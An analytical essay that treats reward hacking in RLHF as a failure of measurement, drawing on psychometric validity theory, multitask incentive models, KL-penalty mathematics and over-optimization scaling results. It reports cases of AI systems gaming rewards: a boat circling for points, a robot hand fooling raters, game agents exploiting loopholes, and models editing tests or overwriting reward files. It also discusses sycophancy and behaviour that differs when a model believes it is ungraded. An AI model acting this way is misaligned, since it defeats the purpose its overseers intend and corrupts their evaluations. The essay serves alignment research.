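# Reward hacking as a measurement failure, and whether defining the goal first prevents it in RLHF

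## What a reward in RLHF is supposed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, on people's judgments of what the models produce. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and training then adjusts the first model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or honesty. But the score is only a proxy for the goal. Training can raise the score while the responses get no better or even get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

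Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1950s. They can't observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly, only answers on a test, so they needed a theory of when a test score counts as a measure of something unobservable. If reward hacking is a failure of measurement, that theory suggests it could be prevented by defining the quality first, then building the measure to fit the definition. The evidence on whether this works in RLHF is mixed.

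### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model with reinforcement learning, which makes a behavior more likely when it earns a higher reward. RLHF is now just one part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Another part rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. RLHF mostly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

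*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in detail for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and, for about 33,000 prompts, to rank between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each of which gives a little evidence about what labelers like.

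The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses score the same, the model predicts a coin flip. If one scores a point higher, the model predicts that a labeler will choose it about 73% of the time.

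This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, which they set at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations. Each additional point of reward for a response raises the log-odds that a labeler picks it over another by a fixed amount, and the formula has no term for helpfulness.

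In the last step the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for producing responses) answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. Most recipes maximize something like

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy $\pi$'s response probabilities diverge from those of its starting point $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, used the penalty to keep the policy from moving too far. Ouyang and colleagues added it specifically to limit over-optimization of the reward model. In practice the penalty can be very weak. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)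 sets $\beta$ to 0.001. The divergence is typically under 100, so the penalty subtracts less than 0.1 from the total reward, and the paper describes it as possibly unnecessary. The penalty also does not measure quality, so it is the same for a departure that adds a missing safety warning as for an equally improbable one that adds padding.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. InstructGPT models also improved on a measure other than labeler preference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, they made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the intended quality, can therefore bring a model considerably closer to the intended behavior.

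### A quality nobody observes

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that answers medical questions. A man writes that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks which painkiller to buy for a sore back. The developer wants the answer to be clinically useful, meaning that it should help the man make a sound decision about his health. A useful answer advises him against ibuprofen, which increases the risk of bleeding, and tells him which signs of bleeding need urgent care.

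The developer never sees that quality, because it depends on what the man does after reading, what else he takes, and what would have happened had he read something different. The available data are raters' choices between pairs of texts, and the reward model generalizes from many such choices. Two inferences therefore separate the score from any clinical outcome: the rater's judgment of which text is better and the reward model's prediction of that judgment.

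Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own project. Their labelers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the user meant. They could not measure honesty directly, because that requires comparing what a model states with what it believes, and nobody could read its beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead and said their tests caught only a small part of it. They stopped asking labelers whether a response was potentially harmful because the question required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. The reward also measured something they did not regard as the final target, because they asked labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

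### Constructs and validity

Psychologists call an unobservable quality of this kind a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A measure is the procedure that produces the score, and it is valid, loosely, if the score reflects the construct. Before their paper, psychologists mostly judged validity by checking whether scores correlated with a criterion. A test of manual skill that predicted job performance counted as valid for hiring, whether or not anyone knew what it measured.

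Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with qualities that no available criterion fully defines. In one of their examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That is enough to predict sweating, but no single correlation is enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. For that, a researcher also needs to show that the test correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and an established anxiety scale (0.68), and that it does not correlate with social class or career aims, because those correlations would suggest that it measures academic ambition.

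Expert ratings are also a fallible measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when psychiatrists rate patients for "compulsive rigidity", the trait is not supposed to mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". Similarly, a reward model learns to predict how much a response appeals to raters, which is not what clinical usefulness is supposed to mean.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers outside it 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. That is a good result for consistency, but the labelers may still have been responding to the wrong thing. If they all overrate a confident tone, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will overrate it too.

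Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, combined the various kinds of validity into a single concept in 1989. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. He uses "score" broadly enough to cover ratings of objects, including the quality of artistic products, so his theory extends easily from people to a model's responses. For him, whether a score keeps its meaning across populations and settings always remains an open empirical question. This question is especially pressing in RLHF because training changes the population of responses that the reward model has to score. A reward model that ranks the starting model's medical answers sensibly may rank the trained policy's answers badly, even though the reward model itself hasn't changed.

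Messick names two threats to validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. One is construct under-representation, in which the measure is too narrow and leaves out part of the quality. In the warfarin case, raters may compare what two answers contain and seldom notice that neither lists the signs of bleeding. The reward then does not favor answers that include them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI assistants, describes a similar problem in data from one medical school's clinical examination, in which students treat simulated patients at a series of stations. Many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety.

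Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in the score caused by something other than the quality being measured. Raters may prefer a long reply with headings and a reassuring tone to two correct sentences, in which case the reward model learns to score length and reassurance. Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, as when a history exam penalizes slow readers, from irrelevant easiness, which makes them too high, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer. Optimization exploits irrelevant easiness because it selects for high scores.

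Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". Communication skill contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power" if that includes explaining one's reasoning. Similarly, a warm tone in a medical answer may be padding, or it may get a frightened patient to call a doctor. The clearest argument for defining the quality first is that nobody can say whether a reward for warmth is an error until someone has said what clinical usefulness includes.

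### Gaming, hacking and reward-seeking

Three terms for misbehavior involving scores name different things, although many authors treat at least two of them as synonyms.

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal statement of a task while defeating its purpose. It can happen in training or in use, even when there is no reward. For example, if a user asks the medical assistant to summarize a drug leaflet in under 100 words, and the assistant returns a 90-word summary that omits every contraindication, it has gamed the request.

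Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it, where the true reward is how good the output is by the intended quality. The classic case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course and earn extra points for hitting targets. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of such incidents, describes how researchers trained a boat using the game's score as the reward. The boat settled in a lagoon and turned in circles, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

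Reward hacking is usually less dramatic in language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) among the most common forms. Both correlate with approval in the comparison data and are easier to produce than a better answer. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. This would be reward hacking if the reward model scored those answers above shorter ones that served the user better, but their length alone does not show that it did.

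Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether or not it cheats. For example, a reward-seeking medical assistant that believes the grader checks doses will get the doses right. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, hacked its reward without representing a grader at all, as far as anyone can tell. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that training a language model on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead it to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, which is at least a precondition for reward-seeking. Measuring reward-seeking itself requires different experiments.

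### A hack as a second cause of the score

The usual explanation for reward hacking is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. His original version, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, holds that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", predicts trouble but doesn't identify where it will arise. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the law covers several distinct failures.

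A causal theory of validity works better here. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects much of the tradition described above. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores, so correlation is not enough. Among an untrained assistant's responses, careful medical answers may well be longer than careless ones, so length correlates with usefulness even though it does not make an answer useful. Once training produces length without care, the correlation collapses, as Goodhart's law predicts. On the causal account, this happens because something other than usefulness has raised the score.

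In an early experiment with human feedback, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's choices between short video clips as the source of reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. Viewers then approved what looked like a grip, when their approval was meant to reward a real one. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped viewers judge depth.

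Everyone on the grasping project knew what grasping meant. The boat-race researchers also knew that the point of a race is to finish it, but they assumed the game's score would reflect that. In both cases the goal was clear and the measure was bad. Writing a definition beforehand might have prompted someone to check the measure against it, but the definition alone would have changed nothing. Clinical usefulness is a harder case because both the goal and the measure have problems.

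Read literally, Borsboom's account requires only that the attribute cause variation in the score. Other causes are allowed, so a reward model that responds to both clinical usefulness and length could pass. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that fits RLHF better. It requires a sufficiently strong causal link and distinguishes the validity potential of a procedure from the realized validity of particular scores. A reward model can have validity potential because better medical answers tend to win comparisons, while the scores it gives to a heavily optimized policy have very little realized validity.

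The condition that the attribute must exist is also hard to verify. Clinical usefulness might be one quality that raters perceive imperfectly, or it might be a combination of accuracy, safety, clarity and fit to the patient that different raters weigh differently. In the second case, there is no single quality for the score to measure. An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with either. A definition can specify which combination the developer means, but it cannot make that combination a single quality.

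### Failures that better measurement would not fix

A model can get a high score in ways that have little to do with what the score measures. A coding model might edit the tests that grade it, or an agent might overwrite the file that stores its reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call this reward tampering, meaning that the agent corrupts the process that generates the reward. They count it as a special case of reward hacking, but note that the boundary is imprecise, since a reward could in principle penalize tampering if it took the relevant parts of the system into account. A tampered score is invalid under the causal account, but a sharper definition of clinical usefulness would not prevent the tampering. Protecting the scoring code requires access controls.

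Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction between flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, and one of their cases involves both. Researchers training agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again. This was a measurement failure, because damage dealt no longer corresponded to battles won. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself, a software security problem that would have remained no matter how well the reward measured winning.

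A valid reward also does not show what a model has learned to pursue. Two medical assistants could earn identical scores from a flawless grader even if training had taught one to meet patients' needs and the other to satisfy the grader. Their answers would differ only when the second assistant believed it was not being graded, and training scores do not cover those cases.

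## Why training neglects what the reward leaves out

A reward for correct doses does not penalize a medical assistant for listing the signs of bleeding, but training on it could still make the assistant stop listing them. Doses and warnings may compete, because effort that goes into getting doses right is not available for anything else. They may also be correlated. Among the answers the model already gives, those with the most precise doses may have the fewest warnings, so favoring precise doses removes warnings too. Economists described the first mechanism long before RLHF existed, and the second follows from the mathematics of the KL penalty. The two mechanisms would lead to neglect under different conditions, which affects what a better definition of the goal could prevent.

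### Competition for limited effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test, and preferred a fixed salary. In the model, an agent divides attention among several tasks, the burden on the agent depends only on the total attention given, and the employer can pay only for what it measures. Paying more for one task then draws attention away from the others.

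The clearest case in Holmström and Milgrom's "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" is a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless if the contractor pays no attention to detail, and suppose the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that work is divided among the tasks. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, so the best contract is a flat fee, even though punctuality is measurable. In general, how strongly an employer should reward one task depends on how well the employer can measure the tasks that compete with it.

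*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to drafting contracts, since both require turning a goal into terms that someone can implement. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the comparison into a formal model with five axioms. Their main result needs only the first four: the quality of an output has several dimensions, the evaluation has fewer, the model's behavior responds to the evaluation, and the model's resources are finite. The fifth is that each additional tool an agent can use creates new qualities, because tools interact.

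Let $w_i$ be what quality $i$ is really worth and $r_i$ the weight the reward gives it. The model behaves as if each quality had an effective weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The alignment gap $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the model's behavior follows the evaluation rather than the intended goal, which the model may already have partly learned. The model divides a fixed budget of effort to maximize $\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the effort spent on quality $i$ and $g_i$ converts effort into quality with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that qualities the evaluation does not cover never get more effort than they would under the ideal division, and that the total true value is lower than it would be under that division.

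Suppose medical answers have three equally valuable qualities, accuracy, completeness and clarity, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Let the total effort be 1 and the alignment gap be 0.8. The best division of effort makes the marginal return, $\tilde w_i/(2\sqrt{e_i})$, equal across qualities, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. A quality rewarded at its true worth has an effective weight of 1. An unrewarded quality has an effective weight of 0.2, so it gets one twenty-fifth as much effort as the rewarded one.

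| Reward covers | Effort on accuracy | Effort on completeness | Effort on clarity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.35 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 1.54 |
| All three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.73 |
| Accuracy, and completeness at five times its worth | 5.4% | 94.4% | 0.2% | 1.25 |

Adding completeness to the reward makes the answers better overall, but it cuts clarity's share of the effort from 3.7% to 2.0%. A longer list of criteria can therefore do good in total while making the remaining omissions worse. (Whether trained models really lose the qualities that nobody listed is an experimental question, which comes up again with written criteria.)

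In the last row, rewarding completeness at five times its worth gives worse answers than not rewarding it at all. The break-even point in this example is about 3.2 times its worth. So the developer needs a definition that states how much each quality counts, as well as which qualities count.

### A correction to the distortion index

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, that a developer could compute before deployment to predict which qualities a model will overdo. In Corollary 1, they wrongly claim that if every quality has the same production function $g$, a covered quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1 and too little exactly when it is below 1. The budget is fixed, so the effort on one quality also depends on the weights of all the others.

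The correct threshold comes from their own equations. Let $\mu^*$ be the value of a little more budget to the model (the multiplier on its budget constraint), and $\mu^{FB}$ the corresponding value under the ideal division. At the two optima,

$$\tilde w_i\, g'(e_i^*) = \mu^* \quad\text{and}\quad w_i\, g'(e_i^{FB}) = \mu^{FB}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives $g'(e_i^*)/g'(e_i^{FB}) = (\mu^*/\mu^{FB})/D_i$. Since $g'$ falls as effort rises, the model puts too much effort into quality $i$ exactly when $D_i > \mu^*/\mu^{FB}$.

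The two thresholds can give opposite answers. In one example, two qualities are equally valuable, but the reward gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second no weight. With an alignment gap of 0.5, their effective weights are 0.75 and 0.5. The first quality has an index of 0.75, so the corollary predicts that it will get too little effort. With square-root returns, however, it gets 69% of the effort, when the ideal is 50%. The other threshold, the ratio of the multipliers, is 0.64, and the index is above it, which correctly indicates too much effort.

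The last row of the table shows the reverse error, where accuracy has an index of exactly 1 but receives 5.4% of the effort instead of a third. The corollary also says that a higher index means more effort, which is true only if the qualities are equally valuable. The main result still holds, because uncovered qualities always have the lowest index. But a developer can't rule out neglect of a quality just by checking that its reward weight matches its worth, and has to check everything else in the reward too.

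### How much damage neglect can do

In the worked example, true value can't fall below 1 however bad the reward is, because all the effort produces something useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a case without that floor. A designer cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. A machine improves the proxy step by step, under a resource constraint that prevents all the attributes from rising together forever. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

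That might be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility eventually falls below any chosen level under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set.) Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Rewarding any two of these raises total utility for a while and then lowers it.

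The second condition limits what the theorem implies for a single medical answer. The number of warnings in an answer can't fall below zero, so unlimited loss would have to come from later effects, such as many patients losing the habit of calling a doctor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to keep increasing true utility. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the machine doesn't waste resources and the state of the world changes only a little, a proxy built from the currently most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to raise true utility. As those attributes improve, others usually become more sensitive than they are, so the designer has to change the proxy. Even a designer who defined the goal first and knew the full utility function perfectly could therefore need to revise the reward along the way, because the reward in this model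 can cover only a few attributes at a time.

### Correlation under a KL penalty

It isn't obvious that a language model has an effort budget. RLHF with a KL penalty does have a known optimum, though, and it gives a different account of neglect. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to one particular policy,

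$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so that policy is the unique best one. It takes each response's starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the response's score.

It follows that two responses with the same score keep their relative odds from before training. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves a more general form of this result. If the reward ignores warnings, and warnings are unrelated to the score, optimal training doesn't change how often they appear, whereas the effort model predicts that they become less common.

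Warnings do change if they are correlated with something the reward favors. Suppose each response has a few numerical features, and that under the starting policy these follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $S$. Let the reward be linear, with a vector of weights $g$. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function, which *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) calls a linear tilt, gives another Gaussian with the same covariance. The means move by

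$$\frac{Sg}{\beta}.$$

Now suppose the features are completeness and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of $-0.5$. This could happen if answers that list more warnings also contain more mistakes. If the reward includes only completeness, with a weight of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, completeness rises by 2 standard deviations and accuracy falls by 1, even though accuracy isn't in the reward. With a correlation of $+0.5$, accuracy would have risen by 1.

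Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much the developer values each quality. If accuracy and completeness are equally valuable, true reward rises by 1. If accuracy is worth three times as much as completeness, true reward falls by 1. True reward stays the same if accuracy is worth exactly twice as much. A developer who has never decided how to weigh the two can see this happen and still not know whether training is working.

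In general, if $v$ is the vector of true weights, true reward changes by $v^\top S g/\beta$. It falls exactly when true reward and the proxy are negatively correlated among the starting policy's responses. *Steered Not Stirred* gives a version that doesn't need Gaussian features, in which the change in true reward equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between true reward and the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability.

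The linear Gaussian case cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. Halving $\beta$ doubles the change without reversing its sign, because the tilt shifts the averages but leaves the covariances, and therefore any initial trade-off, unchanged.

The true reward can peak only if its relationship with the proxy changes as optimization continues. Suppose the proxy rewards the amount of detail, $x$, while the true reward is $x - x^2/4$, because detail helps until it obscures the main advice. If $x$ starts out as a standard Gaussian, the average true reward changes by $1/\beta - 1/(4\beta^2)$. It rises by 1 as $\beta$ falls to 0.5, returns to its starting value at $\beta = 0.25$, and drops below that value as $\beta$ falls further.

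### Over-optimization curves

The standard measurements of this peak come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

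They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The first has the same form as the example about detail, where the change works out to $\sqrt2\, d - d^2/2$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, where it held.

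Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their scores held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty only stopped training earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

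Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to the proxy's behavior on responses unlike those it was trained on. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, and the gold score is also Gaussian, choosing responses with higher proxy scores always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises.

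This experiment defined its goal perfectly, as whatever the gold model scored highly. No rater was confused and no quality was missing from the labels, yet optimization still drove the gold score down. As in the boat race, defining the goal clearly was not enough. The experiment doesn't measure how much a bad definition adds to the problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

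Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization curves in reinforcement learning also fits the curves for these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length in training changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimization.

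*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can be relied on. It models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and both have light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. If the error has heavy tails, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward by very occasionally producing a response with a hugely inflated score. This adds almost no KL divergence, and the policy is otherwise no better than when it started.

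Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. The highest-scoring text they could find was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence (nats are the unit when logarithms are natural), and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about one kind of failure, but they don't cover errors that depend on the response's true quality, which the researchers think are likely in practice.

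The most recent of these studies is about data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. In theory and experiment, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. With noise-free labels the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains across data sizes, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well. Progress on this curve is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40%. Allowing more divergence than the data supports risks over-optimization.

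### What the impossibility theorem rules out

If larger proxies and more data help, could some simplified reward be completely safe? Skalse and colleagues made this question precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

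Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if every policy is possible, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful simplification of the true reward is therefore hackable if it changes how any policies are ranked.

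The argument is easiest for policies that can pick one of two behaviors at random and stick with it. Suppose two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders, and consider all the random mixtures of a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Any third policy scores the same as some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If those mixtures were different, the one halfway between them would score higher than the third policy under one reward and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the two mixtures must always be the same, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

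Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Suppose the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's choices are deterministic, this reward is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. But if the robot acts at random, cleaning the attic 60% of the time earns more reward than cleaning it 50% of the time and always cleaning the kitchen, although the second policy is much better. Language models choose their words at random, so the random case applies to them.

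The theorem is about whether a bad comparison exists anywhere, and training may never get close to the policies involved. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimization is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking."

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimizing it counts as reward hacking if the true reward ends up lower than it was under that policy. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic controller's proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. By this definition, reward hacking can occur only after the correlation breaks down. The linear Gaussian model therefore never produces it, since a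 positive correlation at the start guarantees improvement.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly call it "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They argue that a single score has to compress many qualities, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. But at the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Compression alone therefore makes fabrication possible but not more common. Fabrication becomes more common only if it also takes less effort to produce or goes along with something the score rewards. Wang and colleagues do think it takes less effort, so their argument also depends on effort being limited.

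Wang and Huang's proof depends heavily on the assumption that effort is fixed. If the reward is removed entirely, every effective weight shrinks by the same factor, so the model divides its effort perfectly and reaches the ideal value of 1.73. Training can therefore only do harm unless the reward is exactly right. That is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, which labelers preferred to GPT-3 by a wide margin. The proof assumes that the untrained model already divides its effort correctly and always uses all of it.

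Suppose instead that each unit of effort lowers the assistant's payoff by the same amount. In the worked example, rewarding accuracy then makes accuracy five times higher and doesn't change completeness or clarity. An assistant that can look things up and reason with no time limit before answering is closer to this case, while one that has to answer in 100 words is closer to having a fixed budget of effort.

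Qualities can also help each other. An assistant that looks up warfarin to check a dose will probably come across its interactions with other drugs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own formula allows for this. When one task is measurable and the other isn't, the best incentive for the measurable task is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measurable and unmeasurable tasks, $C_{12}$ is the rate at which effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the unmeasurable task's marginal cost rises with effort on it. The employer should weaken the incentive if the tasks compete ($C_{12}$ is positive) and strengthen it if they support each other ($C_{12}$ is negative). Wang and Huang reply that imperfect correlation reduces the distortion without removing it. Even if so, a quality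 the reward leaves out can fall short of the ideal and still end up better than it was before training.

The third assumption, and the least visible, is that the reward gives some qualities a weight of exactly zero. Wang and Huang's result depends on this assumption, which is built into the effective weights and does not follow from their axiom of finite evaluation. They present the axiom as undeniable and place no restriction on how the evaluation summarizes quality. A score equal to the sum of accuracy, completeness and clarity satisfies the axiom because it is a single number, yet maximizing it still gives the ideal division of effort.

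The same gap affects Wang and Huang's result about agents. With $T$ tools there are about $T^2/2$ pairs that might interact, and if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than that, the share of qualities covered goes to zero as $T$ grows. They conclude that distortion keeps growing. To the objection that one overall judgment of the outcome could cover all the interactions, they reply that a single score carries only one dimension of feedback. But one dimension is enough if it points in the right direction. The count also treats every interaction as another gap in coverage, however little it matters.

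No real reward will match the true weights exactly, so some distortion is close to certain, but the theorem doesn't address how large it will be. If the reward in the worked example gave clarity half its true weight, true value would be 1.69, about 2% below the ideal. Giving completeness five times its true weight would put true value 28% below the ideal. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole answers could give clarity some weight even if nobody specified it, provided that clearer answers tended to win.

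## Defining the quality wanted before anyone rates it

When developers train a reward model on comparisons alone, the raters decide how much clarity matters, and nobody writes the decision down. The developers could instead write a definition of clarity before collecting any ratings. Social scientists developed a procedure for doing this with qualities such as democracy and ideology.

### Four levels between an idea and a score

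Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought this way of thinking into machine learning. They noticed that computer scientists often treat a quality and their measure of it as the same thing, which makes it hard to see where the two differ. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so a program could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about reoffending.

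*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-level procedure for evaluating AI systems, adapted from *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), an article about measurement in political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is the explicit definition researchers choose from those meanings. The measurement instruments are whatever produces the scores, including classifiers, rater instructions and rules for combining ratings. The measurements are the scores themselves.

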